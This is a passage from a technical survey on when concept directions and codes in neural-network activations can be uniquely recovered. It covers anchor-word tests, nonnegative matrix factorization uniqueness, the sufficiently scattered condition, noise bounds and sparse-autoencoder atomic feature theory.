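| 60° | 10.9° | 38.2° |
| 90° | 14.0° | 61.9° |
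| 120° | 13.9° | 92.2° |

The codes also change, so that an input that is 80 per cent one concept now appears pure and a true 60–40 mixture appears to be 67–33. If the remaining 20 per cent is instead a third direction that all the prompts share, two orthogonal generators each tilt 14 degrees towards it. But the angle between them falls only from 90 to about 87 degrees, so checking that the recovered directions are well separated would miss the problem. Subtracting the activation of a matched neutral prompt removes the shared part if it is equally strong in both prompts.

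*On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* (Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test of the anchor-words assumption. The test looks for a few words, the candidate anchor words, whose patterns of use can best reconstruct those of every word. It rejects the assumption if the remaining error is larger than chance variation in word counts would explain. In transcripts of 148 meetings of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, the test rejected the assumption for discussions of policy strategy but did not reject it for discussions of economic conditions.

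A similar test for activations could choose candidate pure inputs from one set of prompts, then fit each activation from a second set as a nonnegative combination of the candidates' activations. The second set should vary syntax, length and topic as widely as possible. If an activation falls clearly outside the candidates' cone, then a candidate is impure, a generator is missing, or the activation is an outlier. The threshold for "clearly" is harder to set than for word counts, because activations have no standard model of chance variation. One could base it on how much activations vary between paraphrases that should leave the concepts unchanged.

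The test can show that some candidate inputs are impure, but passing it doesn't prove that they are all pure. Suppose there are three concepts, and the purest input for each has 80 per cent of that concept and 10 per cent of each of the others. The cone of these three inputs contains exactly the mixtures with at least 10 per cent of each concept. An input with proportions of 50, 50 and 0 per cent lies outside the cone, so the candidates fail. If every input has at least 10 per cent of each concept, the candidates pass, even though each is 10 degrees from the true generator when the generators are orthogonal unit vectors. With only two generators, the test can never fail on noiseless data, because the two outermost activations always enclose the rest. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues show that a factorization with anchor words always exists for two topics, and they prove that their test detects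 violations only when no such factorization exists. Their test also requires the number of topics or an upper bound on it.

The 50–50 input is useful because it lacks the third concept. Such mixed inputs can sometimes determine the cone without any pure inputs, which is the idea behind the sufficiently scattered condition.

### When only some generators are unique

Some concepts may have pure inputs while others do not. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) studies when a single generator is unique even though others are not. It assumes that W and H are nonnegative and that r equals the rank of X. A generator is then unique if some input uses it alone and the other r − 1 generators are linearly independent on the rows of W where it is zero.

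In one of their examples, the data are three activations:

- a = (2, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- b = (2, 3, 1, 2, 1)
- c = (2, 1, 3, 2, 2)

Taking each activation as its own generator gives an exact factorization in which every input is pure. In the last two rows, the generator a is zero, while b and c have the linearly independent entries (2, 1) and (2, 2), so a is unique. But b is not unique, because b − ½a = (1, 2.5, 0.5, 2, 1) is also nonnegative. If this vector replaces b as the second generator, b becomes a mixture of it and a. The same change works for c. Separable codes therefore do not guarantee uniqueness when non-separable factorizations are also allowed.

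Because nonnegative numbers cannot cancel, any generator that contributes to a pure input must be zero in every row where that input's activation is zero. The data have rank r − 1 in those rows, so at least r − 1 generators must have a nonzero entry there. Only one generator is left that can contribute to the pure input, so it must point in the same direction as that input.

Deleting the last row of the example breaks the second condition, because a is then zero in only one row. The three shortened activations also have an exact factorization with the generators (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2), where a is the sum of the first two. So a expresses one concept alone in one factorization and an equal mixture of two in another. In a ReLU layer, recording too few neurons can therefore make an otherwise unique generator ambiguous.

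Gillis and Rajkó also provide an algorithm that checks which generators in a given factorization are unique. Once one generator is certified as unique, the algorithm can sometimes certify others by using only the inputs that cannot contain the first. In a chemical mixture of five compounds, it certified the changes in concentration over time for two compounds and the spectrum of one. A researcher could therefore report the certified generators and describe the others as unresolved.

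With real data, such a certificate usually applies to the approximation WH, not to X. In a collection of 9,394 documents, Gillis and Rajkó certified the factorizations for every number of topics from 1 to 100, but the word counts had a rank of at least 800. A different approximation that fits the counts almost as well could have different topics. The certificate also requires nonnegative generators. In the residual stream, a negative entry in one generator can cancel a positive entry in another, so zeros in a pure input no longer limit which generators could have produced it.

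## Recovering the cone when no input expresses one concept alone

An input that lacks a concept entirely also helps determine the cone, because its activation lies on the face opposite that concept's generator. With three concepts, the cone has three flat faces, and each generator runs along an edge where two of them meet. Enough activations on each face can therefore determine the generators even if none lies on an edge. The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) specifies how widely the codes must spread for this to work.

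### The sufficiently scattered condition

The SSC requires the cone of the codes, meaning the conic hull of the columns of H, to contain the round cone introduced earlier, C = {x : x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1)·‖x‖}. It also requires the boundaries of the two cones to touch only where C touches the faces of the nonnegative orthant, which happens along the lines through points with one zero and r − 1 ones, such as (0, 1, 1). Barbarino and colleagues note that this second requirement typically holds when the first does and serves to exclude borderline cases.

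The axis of C is the code with equal amounts of every concept. The cosine of its half-angle is √((r − 1)/r), so C narrows as the number of concepts grows, while the pure codes move further from the axis:

| Concepts (r) | Half-angle of C | Angle from the axis to a pure code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 45° |
| 3 | 35.3° | 54.7° |
| 10 | 18.4° | 71.6° |
| 100 | 5.7° | 84.3° |

With two concepts, C fills the whole quadrant. The codes can contain it only if there are pure inputs on each axis, so the SSC is the same as separability when r = 2. Adding mixed inputs therefore could not have corrected the earlier example in the plane. With three or more concepts, the SSC is weaker than separability.

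### Three concepts mixed in pairs

Suppose the codes are the six orderings of (1, a, 0), with a between 0 and 1. Each input contains one concept at full strength, a second at strength a, and none of the third.

The cone of these codes has six flat faces if a is strictly between 0 and 1. Three lie on the walls of the orthant, where one code is zero, and C touches them where the second requirement allows. The other three cut off the corners. The one nearest the first axis passes through (1, a, 0) and (1, 0, a), and every code satisfies x₂ + x₃ ≥ a·x₁, so the vector (−a, 1, 1) is perpendicular to this face. C lies on the inner side of a face exactly when the entries of the perpendicular vector add up to at least its length. For this face, the condition is 2 − a ≥ √(2 + a²). Squaring both sides gives 4 − 4a + a² ≥ 2 + a², or a ≤ 0.5. At exactly 0.5, C touches this face away from the orthant's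 walls, which the second requirement forbids. The SSC therefore holds only for a below 0.5.

An input may contain a second concept at almost half the strength of the first, so the purest inputs need to be only slightly more than two-thirds pure. But the third concept must be absent, and for every pair of concepts, the data must include inputs where each one is the stronger.

When a is above 0.5, a smaller, incorrect cone also fits the data. For a = 0.8, define each concept's new code as the sum of the other two codes minus 0.8 times its own, all divided by 1.2. The code (1, 0.8, 0) becomes (0, 0.3, 1.5). The other five codes also stay nonnegative, and a matching change to the generators leaves every activation unchanged. Each new generator is 0.56 times the sum of two true generators minus 0.11 times the third, and the new generators span 44 per cent of the original volume. A rule that selects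 for small volume would therefore return the incorrect cone, giving each input a code of zero for its strongest concept and its highest code for the concept it lacks. At a = 0.5, the same construction, with 0.5 replacing 0.8 and 1.5 replacing 1.2, turns (1, 0.5, 0) into (0, 0.5, 1) without changing the volume, so the rule could not distinguish the two cones.

The SSC permits far more mixing when there are more concepts. Suppose each input contains k of the r concepts in equal amounts, and every such combination occurs. The vector perpendicular to each face that cuts off a corner now has one entry of 1 − k and r − 1 entries of 1. Its entries sum to r − k, which exceeds its length, √(r − 1 + (k − 1)²), exactly when k is less than r/2. With ten concepts, the SSC still holds when every input mixes four of them equally, so that no concept makes up more than 25 per cent of any input. The data must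 then cover all 210 combinations, or enough of them to enclose C.

### Two uniqueness theorems

As before, if r equals the rank of X, any other factorization with r generators has codes TH and generators WT⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T. Each row t of T combines the old codes into one new code, which must be nonnegative for every input. If the true codes satisfy the SSC, the entries of any such t sum to at least its Euclidean length, with equality only if t has a single nonzero entry. Both theorems follow from this property.

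The minimum-volume theorem comes from *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017). The criterion fixes the scale of the factors by making each concept's codes sum to one over the whole data set. Among all exact factorizations with nonnegative codes, it selects the one with the smallest det(WᵀW), which is the squared volume of the box that the generators span. If the true codes satisfy the SSC and the true generators are linearly independent, this recovers both factors up to order and scale.

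The rows of H and of TH all sum to one, so the rows of T must too. Each row of T therefore has length at most one. The absolute value of det T is at most the product of these lengths, so it is also at most one. The alternative generators span the original volume divided by |det T|, so their volume is at least as large. The two volumes are equal only if every row of T has a single nonzero entry, in which case T only reorders the concepts.

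The proof does not use the signs of the generators, so the theorem covers the residual stream, where generators must have negative entries. Earlier minimum-volume results did not cover it in general, because they required each input's codes to sum to one, and rescaling the activations cannot arrange this when generators have mixed signs. Requiring each concept's codes to sum to one over the data set instead loses no generality, because the scale of a generator is arbitrary. It also avoids amplifying noise by rescaling individual activations. The remote-sensing researcher Craig conjectured the earlier version in 1994, and according to a review by Fu and colleagues, two groups proved it in 2015.

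When the generators are nonnegative, the cone can be identified without the volume criterion. Huang and colleagues proved that an NMF is unique if the columns of H and the rows of W both satisfy the SSC. We scale T so that its rows sum to one, which again gives |det T| ≤ 1, so nonnegative codes keep the cone from shrinking. The new generators WT⁻¹ must also be nonnegative, so the length of each column of T⁻¹ is at most the sum of its entries. Since the rows of T sum to one, the rows of T⁻¹ do as well, and its r column sums average one. The product of these sums is then at most one, so |det T⁻¹| ≤ 1 and the cone cannot grow either. Since the two determinants multiply to one, both must equal one in absolute value, and again T can only reorder the concepts.

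A row of W lists how strongly each concept drives one neuron. The SSC on these rows requires neurons that respond to some concepts and not at all to others. This is plausible in a ReLU layer but cannot hold in the residual stream.

Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so a factorization can be unique without them. Suppose each of three concepts drives its own neuron, so that W is the identity matrix, and the codes are the orderings of (1, a, 0) with a = 0.8. The codes fail the SSC, but the smaller wrong cone has generators with entries of −0.11, which NMF does not allow. NMF is unique here for every a below 1, because the data include two different directions on each wall of the orthant, and the full orthant is the only cone with three nonnegative generators that contains them all. The minimum-volume criterion without a sign constraint would still return the wrong cone.

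### When one concept implies another

The SSC requires exact zeros in the codes. For each concept i, the cone of the codes must contain the point with zero for that concept and one for every other. Nonnegative amounts cannot cancel, so only inputs that entirely lack concept i can combine to give this point. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, use this requirement as a quick preliminary test and note that each concept must be absent from at least r − 1 inputs.

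Suppose a network has separate generators for "dog" and "animal", and every input that activates "dog" also activates "animal". The condition requires a point with one unit of "dog" on the face where "animal" is absent. But inputs without "animal" have no "dog" either, so no combination of them can produce that point. The condition fails, and collecting more inputs of the same kind does not help.

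If the "animal" code is at least half the "dog" code wherever "dog" is active, a different cone fits the same data. We can add half the "animal" generator to the "dog" generator and subtract half of each "dog" code from the matching "animal" code. All codes stay nonnegative and every reconstruction is unchanged. If the old generators were nonnegative, the new ones are too, so both solutions are equally good under NMF. The subtraction also lowers the total of the "animal" codes, and restoring that total to one shortens the "animal" generator. The wrong cone therefore has the smaller volume, and the minimum-volume criterion favors it. An input with codes of 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal" now has an "animal" code of zero, so anyone using that code to detect animals would miss it.

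Whether one concept can appear without another depends on the network's codes, not the meanings of the words. Every dog is an animal, but a network might represent "animal" only when the text makes it relevant, and then some inputs would have "dog" without "animal". Conversely, two logically independent concepts can always occur together in the chosen prompts. New prompts can separate those concepts, but nothing can separate "dog" from "animal" if the network itself always activates "animal" with "dog".

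A concept that is present in every input causes the same failure, because no input lies on the face of the cone where that concept's code is zero. If all the prompts are in English, the code for English is never zero, and adding French prompts might supply the missing zeros. Small but nonzero codes are less damaging. If every input contains at least 10 per cent of each concept, as in the earlier example with three concepts, and the data are otherwise well spread, the minimum-volume cone shrinks until its generators are the same 80–10–10 mixtures.

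### Noise

The theorems above assume that WH equals X exactly. The SSC is not enough with noise, because at any noise level, however small, some data have a minimum-volume solution far from the true one. Barbarino and colleagues (November 2025) proved that the minimum-volume criterion tolerates some noise under a stronger condition, the expanded SSC. This condition replaces √(r − 1) in the definition of C with a smaller number p, which widens the round cone, and requires the codes to contain the part of the widened cone inside the nonnegative orthant. At p = 1, that part is the whole orthant, so the condition becomes separability. As p approaches √(r − 1), the condition approaches the ordinary SSC.

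Let ε be the largest error in any activation, measured by Euclidean length, and let the solver choose the smallest-volume factorization that fits every activation to within ε. Write σ for the smallest singular value of W, and let q = √(r − p²). For three or more concepts, the general guarantee requires ε to be at most a constant times

(min(q, √2) − 1)² · (σ / r^4.5) · (q² / p²).

The error in each generator is then at most proportional to the square root of ε, so reducing the noise a hundredfold shrinks the bound only tenfold.

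The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it cannot certify that a particular data set is clean enough. It does show how quickly the guarantee weakens as inputs become more mixed. Applied to the orderings of (1, a, 0), after rescaling each input's codes to sum to one, it gives:

| a | Purity of the purest inputs | p | Permitted noise, relative to pure inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
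| 0.25 | 80% | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 71% | 1.35 | 0.015 |
| 0.49 | 67% | 1.41 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.41 | 0 |

At a = 0.4, the noiseless theorem still guarantees exact recovery, but the permitted noise is only 1.5 per cent of the level allowed with pure inputs. Having ten times as many concepts reduces the permitted noise by a factor of about 30,000 if the rest of the bound stays the same. Barbarino and colleagues do not know whether their bounds are tight, so the criterion may tolerate much more noise in practice.

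A second bound applies to nearly separable data, where p exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/r. It limits the error to a term proportional to the noise itself plus a term proportional to r(p − 1). Without noise the true error is zero, so the second term is then an artefact of the proof. For fully separable data, this bound can be better than the one for ordinary successive projection, but successive projection with the preliminary transformation described earlier has a better guarantee than either. If there is good evidence of pure inputs, there is little reason to minimise volume instead of using that method.

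The assumptions are strong for network activations. Each input's codes must sum to one, which the noiseless theorem of 2017 did not require, so the guarantee does not extend to concepts whose strengths vary independently. The noise limit applies to every activation, so one outlier can violate it. The guarantee also covers only the global minimum, not a local minimum where an algorithm might stop. Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

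### A condition that depends on the generators

The SSC requires the codes to enclose the same round cone whatever the generators are, but the condition that Dorrell and colleagues derive for nonnegative affine autoencoders depends on the generators. Their condition is also necessary, not only sufficient, so if it fails, the best autoencoder of this type must mix concepts.

Each layer of the autoencoder is affine, meaning linear plus an offset, and each hidden unit computes one code. As described earlier, training penalises the squared size of the codes and the weights, with λ setting how heavily the weights count. The ellipsoid that the convex hull of the mean-centred codes must enclose is {x : xᵀF⁻¹x = 1}, where

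F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ.

G = WᵀW contains the dot products of the generators, Σ is the covariance of the codes, and D is a diagonal scaling matrix. The formula for D makes each diagonal entry of F equal to the squared distance from a concept's mean code to its nearer extreme. The ellipsoid therefore just reaches that extreme in each coordinate, much as C reaches the faces of the orthant. A further requirement again rules out contact anywhere else.

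The off-diagonal entries of F tilt the ellipsoid. With two concepts, generators that point in similar directions tilt it towards inputs where both codes are high or both are low, while generators that point in opposing directions tilt it towards inputs where one code is high and the other is low. A positive correlation between the codes also tilts it towards inputs where one is high and the other is low. Alignment between generators therefore changes which combinations of concepts the data must contain, and can prevent recovery or make it possible.

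In the earlier example of "dog" and "animal", suppose inputs are equally likely to contain neither concept, "animal" alone, or both, and any concept present has strength one. The hull of these codes is a triangle that lacks the corner for "dog" without "animal". When λ is very small, whether the autoencoder recovers both concepts depends on whether the angle between the generators is above or below 60 degrees. If the generators are at right angles, the correlation between the codes tilts the ellipse towards the missing corner, and the condition fails. The autoencoder can then lower its loss by adding a third hidden unit that mixes the two concepts, responding only to animals other than dogs. If the generators are 55 degrees apart, their alignment outweighs the correlation. The ellipse tilts the other way and fits inside the triangle, so the autoencoder recovers both concepts.

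This does not quite recover the cone. The hidden unit for "animal" is active when no animal is present, because that state is rarer in the data and so takes less total activity to encode. The theorem allows this, since it requires only that each hidden unit depend on at most one concept, possibly with a reversed sign and a shifted zero. It identifies the line each generator lies on, but reading the weights as a concept cone could give the wrong direction and apex.

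The result applies to this training objective, which penalises the squares of the codes. A typical SAE instead penalises the sum or the number of active codes, and it usually has more generators than dimensions. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that similar ideas can extend to dictionary learning, which fits the data with sparse codes, but they have not proved it. Their main theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, though they also derive a version that allows some reconstruction error in exchange for lower penalties.

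### Checking the condition on data

Deciding whether a matrix of codes satisfies the SSC is NP-hard. Gillis and Luce describe the first algorithm that checks it exactly, up to machine precision. The algorithm first runs the quick test for implied and ever-present concepts, which requires only linear programs. It then searches for the longest vector x whose entries sum to one and whose dot product with every code is nonnegative. Such a vector could serve as a row of T in the proofs above. The SSC holds if the maximum length is one and only the pure codes attain it.

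In the (1, a, 0) example, the vector to check is (−a, 1, 1)/(2 − a). Its length is 0.92 for a = 0.4 and 1.10 for a = 0.6, so the case a = 0.6 fails. The quick test would have missed this failure because, for any a, adding (0, 1, a) and (0, a, 1) gives a multiple of (0, 1, 1), the point used in the test.

Gillis and Luce ran the search with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that can find global solutions to such problems. They tested it on random codes with a fixed number of active concepts per input. For up to ten concepts, the average check took at most 6.3 seconds in any setting. With 20 concepts, 200 inputs and between 4 and 14 active concepts per input, at least 15 of the 20 runs in each setting reached the five-minute limit. A run that times out without finding a violation is some evidence for the SSC, but not proof. The factorizations of language-model neurons described earlier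 used 100 to 400 generators, far more than were tested here.

More data makes the SSC easier to satisfy. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) cites a proof that codes drawn uniformly at random become more likely to satisfy the SSC as their number grows, and that they satisfy it more easily than separability. In Gillis and Luce's experiments, increasing the inputs per concept from five to ten let more matrices pass, including some with more active concepts per input. It also made the quick test more reliable. With 8 or 9 concepts, four active at a time, and five inputs per concept, 7 of 20 matrices passed the quick test but failed the full one. With ten inputs per concept, this happened only five times across all settings.

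Fu and colleagues are more optimistic in their review, reporting that random codes satisfy the SSC with very high probability if each concept is absent from r − 1 inputs. That cannot be right in general if r − 1 is the exact number. With three concepts, each would be absent from two inputs, and the SSC requires one of those inputs to contain more of the first remaining concept and the other to contain more of the second. Random codes meet this requirement about half the time for each concept, so only about one time in eight for all three. For each concept, it is safer to collect many inputs that lack it and in which the other concepts vary widely.

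Gillis and Luce also applied minimum-volume NMF to five standard hyperspectral images, which record reflected light at many wavelengths, and checked the codes it returned. The images contained three to seven materials, and 40 to 53 per cent of the codes were zero. The codes for three images passed, those for one failed the quick test, and those for another passed the quick test but failed the full check. No check took more than 15 seconds.

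These checks used the recovered codes, but the theorems require the true codes to satisfy the SSC. In the example with a = 0.8, the true codes fail the SSC, and the minimum-volume criterion returns the wrong cone. The codes in that cone are the orderings of (1.5, 0.3, 0), which are five-to-one mixtures, equivalent to a = 0.2, so they pass the check by a wide margin. Passing does show that no other cone of equal or smaller volume fits the data, but in this cone each input's highest code is for the concept that input lacks.

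We can infer more about the true codes from a failed check than from a passed one. If the recovered codes fail, the true codes must also violate the SSC, provided that the fit is exact, the number of generators is right and the solver has found the global minimum. Under these conditions, the minimum-volume solution would reproduce any true codes that satisfied the SSC, so the recovered codes would pass.

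## Recovering concepts that outnumber the dimensions

The minimum-volume theorem and most other results so far need linearly independent generators, which limits a cone to one generator per dimension. SAEs exceed this limit to allow for superposition. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, for example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) train SAEs with up to 131,072 generators in a space of 3,072 dimensions. With so many generators, the cone they generate can be the entire space. Such a cone has no edges to recover, and it places no constraint on the activations because it contains every vector.

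### When the whole cone fills the space

J. G. Wendel's formula of 1962 gives the probability of this for random directions. Suppose N directions in d dimensions are drawn independently, each as likely as its opposite, and any d of them are linearly independent. The probability that their nonnegative combinations fill the space is

1 − [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)] / 2^(N − 1),

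where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is also the chance of getting at least d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At N = 2d the chance is exactly one half, because 2d − 1 tosses always give either at least d heads or at least d tails. In ten dimensions, the probability is 9 per cent for 15 directions, 50 per cent for 20, 97 per cent for 30 and 99.95 per cent for 40. At N = 4d, just over a quarter of the tosses need to be heads, which is almost certain when d is large. The largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues have more than 30 generators per dimension.

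Trained dictionaries are not random, so the formula does not determine whether a particular SAE's cone is pointed. If every generator is nonnegative, as could happen in a ReLU layer, the cone is pointed however many generators there are. Pairs of nearly opposite directions make a full cone more likely, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

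If the learned offset equals the mean activation, any dictionary that rebuilds the centred activations exactly must generate the whole space they span. The linear program mentioned earlier can check whether a trained dictionary's cone is pointed.

### Small cones from few generators

If at most K of an SAE's generators are active for each input, each activation lies in a small cone with at most K edges. The collection of these small cones can be unique even when the cone formed by all the generators is uninformative.

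The earlier cone in the plane, with edges at 10 and 80 degrees, cannot reveal a third generator at 45 degrees. But if each input expresses exactly one of the three concepts, the activations lie on just three rays, one along each generator.

With more than one active generator, uniqueness depends on the dictionary. If every set of 2K generators is linearly independent, two different codes with at most K active generators cannot produce the same activation, because their difference would be a nonzero combination of at most 2K generators that equals zero. This condition is equivalent to the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, exceeding 2K. Uniqueness fails for the square pyramid described earlier when K = 2, because a + c = b + d. In four dimensions, any number of generators can satisfy the condition for K = 2. For example, the vectors (1, t, t², t³) for distinct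 values of t satisfy it because any four of them are linearly independent.

With many generators in four dimensions, some sets of four are nearly linearly dependent, so a little noise can change the codes a lot. Peng and colleagues therefore require unit-length generators and a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The distance between two sparse codes is then at most 1/γ times the distance between their activations. If two generators are 10 degrees apart, γ is at most 0.12, and a small error in an activation can cause an error eight times as large in its code.

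The data must also contain enough combinations of concepts. If two concepts always appear together in fixed proportions, a single generator can replace both. Peng and colleagues call the codes rich if, for every set of K generators, the codes that use only that set cannot be covered by finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. This requires every combination of K concepts to occur in infinitely many different proportions.

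No finite data set is rich in this sense when K is 2 or more, because finitely many codes lie on finitely many lines. Richness is therefore a strong assumption about all the inputs a network could receive. There are about 10^80 ways to choose 32 generators from 4,096, and some combinations are impossible, such as two different first letters for the same word. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition. For each concept, they require pairs of inputs that share only that concept. For any two concepts, they also require pairs of inputs that have no concepts in common, where one input contains the first concept and the other contains the second. The codes must also vary in every direction within each combination that occurs.

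### How constraints on codes and generators combine

Squires and Ravikumar's intersection theorem is a general result on how constraints on the codes and on the generators work together. They treat a model as a distribution of codes plus a map from codes to activations. If two such models produce the same activations, then under the theorem's conditions some transformation turns the codes of one into those of the other. This transformation must leave the codes with an allowed distribution, and it must correspond to a change between two allowed maps. Each requirement defines a set of transformations, and the model is identifiable if the two sets have only harmless transformations in common.

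Suppose two concepts have linearly independent generators and codes that vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 3.46, so that each code has a variance of one. The map is linear, so the second requirement allows every invertible 2 × 2 matrix. The first requires the new codes to be independent with a variance of one. Only rotations and reflections keep the codes uncorrelated with these variances. But the codes fill a square, and rotating it by 30 degrees, for example, makes them dependent, because near a corner the value of one code almost determines the other. The only matrices left reorder the concepts or reverse their signs, and requiring nonnegative codes excludes the reversals. If the codes were Gaussian, their distribution would have the same shape after any rotation, so the generators could not be uniquely identified.

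This example is a case of independent component analysis, which requires the concepts to be statistically independent, and related concepts are not. Squires and Ravikumar also apply the theorem to sparse dictionaries. If at most s codes are active and every dictionary has a spark above 2s, the only remaining ambiguity is reordering and rescaling. They note that an ordinary SAE lacks this guarantee because it enforces the sparsity but not the spark condition, although one can check the dictionary after training.

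### The theory of atomic features

The result for sparse dictionaries assumes a fixed number of generators and a fixed limit on how many can be active. Nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng and colleagues ask whether a dictionary can still be unique when both numbers vary.

Their postulate is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. There are M generators of unit length, which they call atomic directions, and the network builds the representation of every input as a nonnegative combination of at most K of them. The dictionary also satisfies the condition with γ above. They then consider any rival dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly and satisfies the corresponding condition, with m generators and at most k active. They call the rival efficient if it meets any one of three conditions:

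- it has the same two numbers, m = M and k = K;
- it uses fewer active generators, k < K;
- it has fewer generators and less than twice as many active ones, m < M and k < 2K.

By Theorem 1, if the codes are rich, every efficient dictionary is the atomic one, up to reordering. Therefore, no dictionary can describe the inputs with fewer active generators, and a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K generators for some input. In the example with three rays, M is 3 and K is 1. If we drop the generator at 45 degrees, inputs on that ray need both of the others, which is exactly 2K generators.

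The proof starts with a set of K atomic directions and all the representations that use only these. Each representation must also be a combination of some set of k rival generators, and there are finitely many such sets. Because the codes are rich, the representations cannot be divided among finitely many smaller subspaces, so a single set of rival generators must span all K atomic directions, and k is at least K. If m = M and k = K, each set of K atomic directions spans the same subspace as exactly one set of K rival generators. Two sets of atomic directions that share only one member span subspaces that meet in a single line. The matching rival subspaces meet in the same line, so it contains a rival generator. The generator's sign is then fixed because the codes are nonnegative.

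For smaller dictionaries, the proof links each atomic direction to the rival generators needed to rebuild it. If k is below 2K, any K atomic directions together link to fewer than 2K different rivals, and any set of up to 2K atomic directions links to at least as many rivals as it has members. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that each atomic direction can be paired with a different rival, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller. They also verified their theoretical results in the proof-checking language Lean.

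Another theorem shows that, for almost every choice of atomic directions, a smaller exact dictionary with M′ generators, where M′ is still more than d, needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them to be active. In 3,072 dimensions, removing a tenth of the generators would push this minimum above 300.

Theorem 1 does not rule out larger dictionaries, or dictionaries of the same size that use more generators per input. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which trained SAEs do not achieve.

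### Dictionaries with too few generators

There may be far more atomic directions than entries in any SAE's dictionary, so Peng and colleagues also study dictionaries that are too small and only approximate the data. They use an example to show why merging concepts may not help such a dictionary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could coin one word for the pair, but would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree alone. This vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it makes descriptions longer.

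Their recovery principle turns this into a theorem about a particular distribution of inputs. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of pᵢ over all but the m most common atoms. If a dictionary of size m has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom with pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), for some constant C that does not depend on m or M. An atom is recovered if some learned generator points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs.

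The theorem assumes that exactly K atoms are active in every input, that the dictionary uses the same K, and that the codes vary over their full range. For any two atoms, the second must also be inactive in at least a fixed fraction of the inputs where the first is active. This last condition is much weaker than requiring every combination of atoms to occur.

As a dictionary grows, it should therefore recover more of the most common atoms, but the guarantee covers a shrinking fraction of the dictionary. If an atom's share of inputs falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m. With K = 32, the constant in the proof exceeds 10^2900. Because no share can exceed one, the theorem guarantees nothing until the omitted atoms almost never occur. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues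 say that the bound is probably not tight.

They extend the principle to hierarchies in which a parent concept is active whenever one of its children is. Such data violate the condition that each atom sometimes appears without the other, and the directions are no longer unique. Let a be the parent's direction with code p, and b the child's with code c. For any λ ≥ 0,

p·a + c·b = (p + λc)·a + c·(b − λa).

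The right-hand side replaces the child's direction with b − λa. If a and b are orthogonal and λ = 1, the new direction is 45 degrees from the true one, and steering with it would weaken the parent concept while strengthening the child. However, both codes are still active on exactly the same inputs as before. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees that we can recover which inputs each concept is active on, but not its direction.

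It assumes that a child's code can be much larger than its parent's, so subtracting any fixed multiple of the child's code from the parent's would make some codes negative. This avoids the worse failure in the earlier example of "dog" and "animal", where the parent's code could fall to zero.

### Tests on text embeddings

The theory predicts that many generators in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different texts will share generators, and that large enough SAEs will recover both parents and children.

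Peng and colleagues tested them on two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes on about 90 million embeddings, allowing between 32 and 128 active generators. They paired generators from different SAEs one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a generator as persistent if it had a partner in every larger SAE.

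| Generators | Larger SAEs compared | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

Chance cannot explain these matches, because the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 0.02. The share is lowest for the SAEs with 32,768 generators, even though their generators needed partners in only two other SAEs. This fits a theory in which rarer atoms are recovered less reliably, but it also fits the fact that SAEs are generally unstable across random seeds. When the researchers compared the codes instead of the directions, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini SAE's 4,096 generators and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron SAE's were persistent. Generators that were active on more inputs were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. However, common concepts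 have more training examples, so many other methods would also estimate them more consistently.

For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 generators on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the generators had partners across collections. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent. But one collection contains all the others, and only two of the ten pairs have no data sets in common. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate its directions within a subspace where the variation is nearly equal. Cluster centres would be a harder baseline, because similar texts could produce similar centres even if there were no atoms.

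For the third, they looked for generators that detect the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. Average detection was best at the two largest SAE sizes for every level of these hierarchies. Detection of a parent concept can fall and then recover as the SAE grows, as it did for words beginning with "a". With 512 generators, one generator detected between 88 and 100 per cent of the words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best candidate detected all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 per cent of the other three groups, because separate generators now detected those. With 131,072, it again detected at least 93 per cent of each group. The dip disappeared when smaller SAEs could use as many active generators as the largest, so the limit on active generators may have caused it, rather than the number available.

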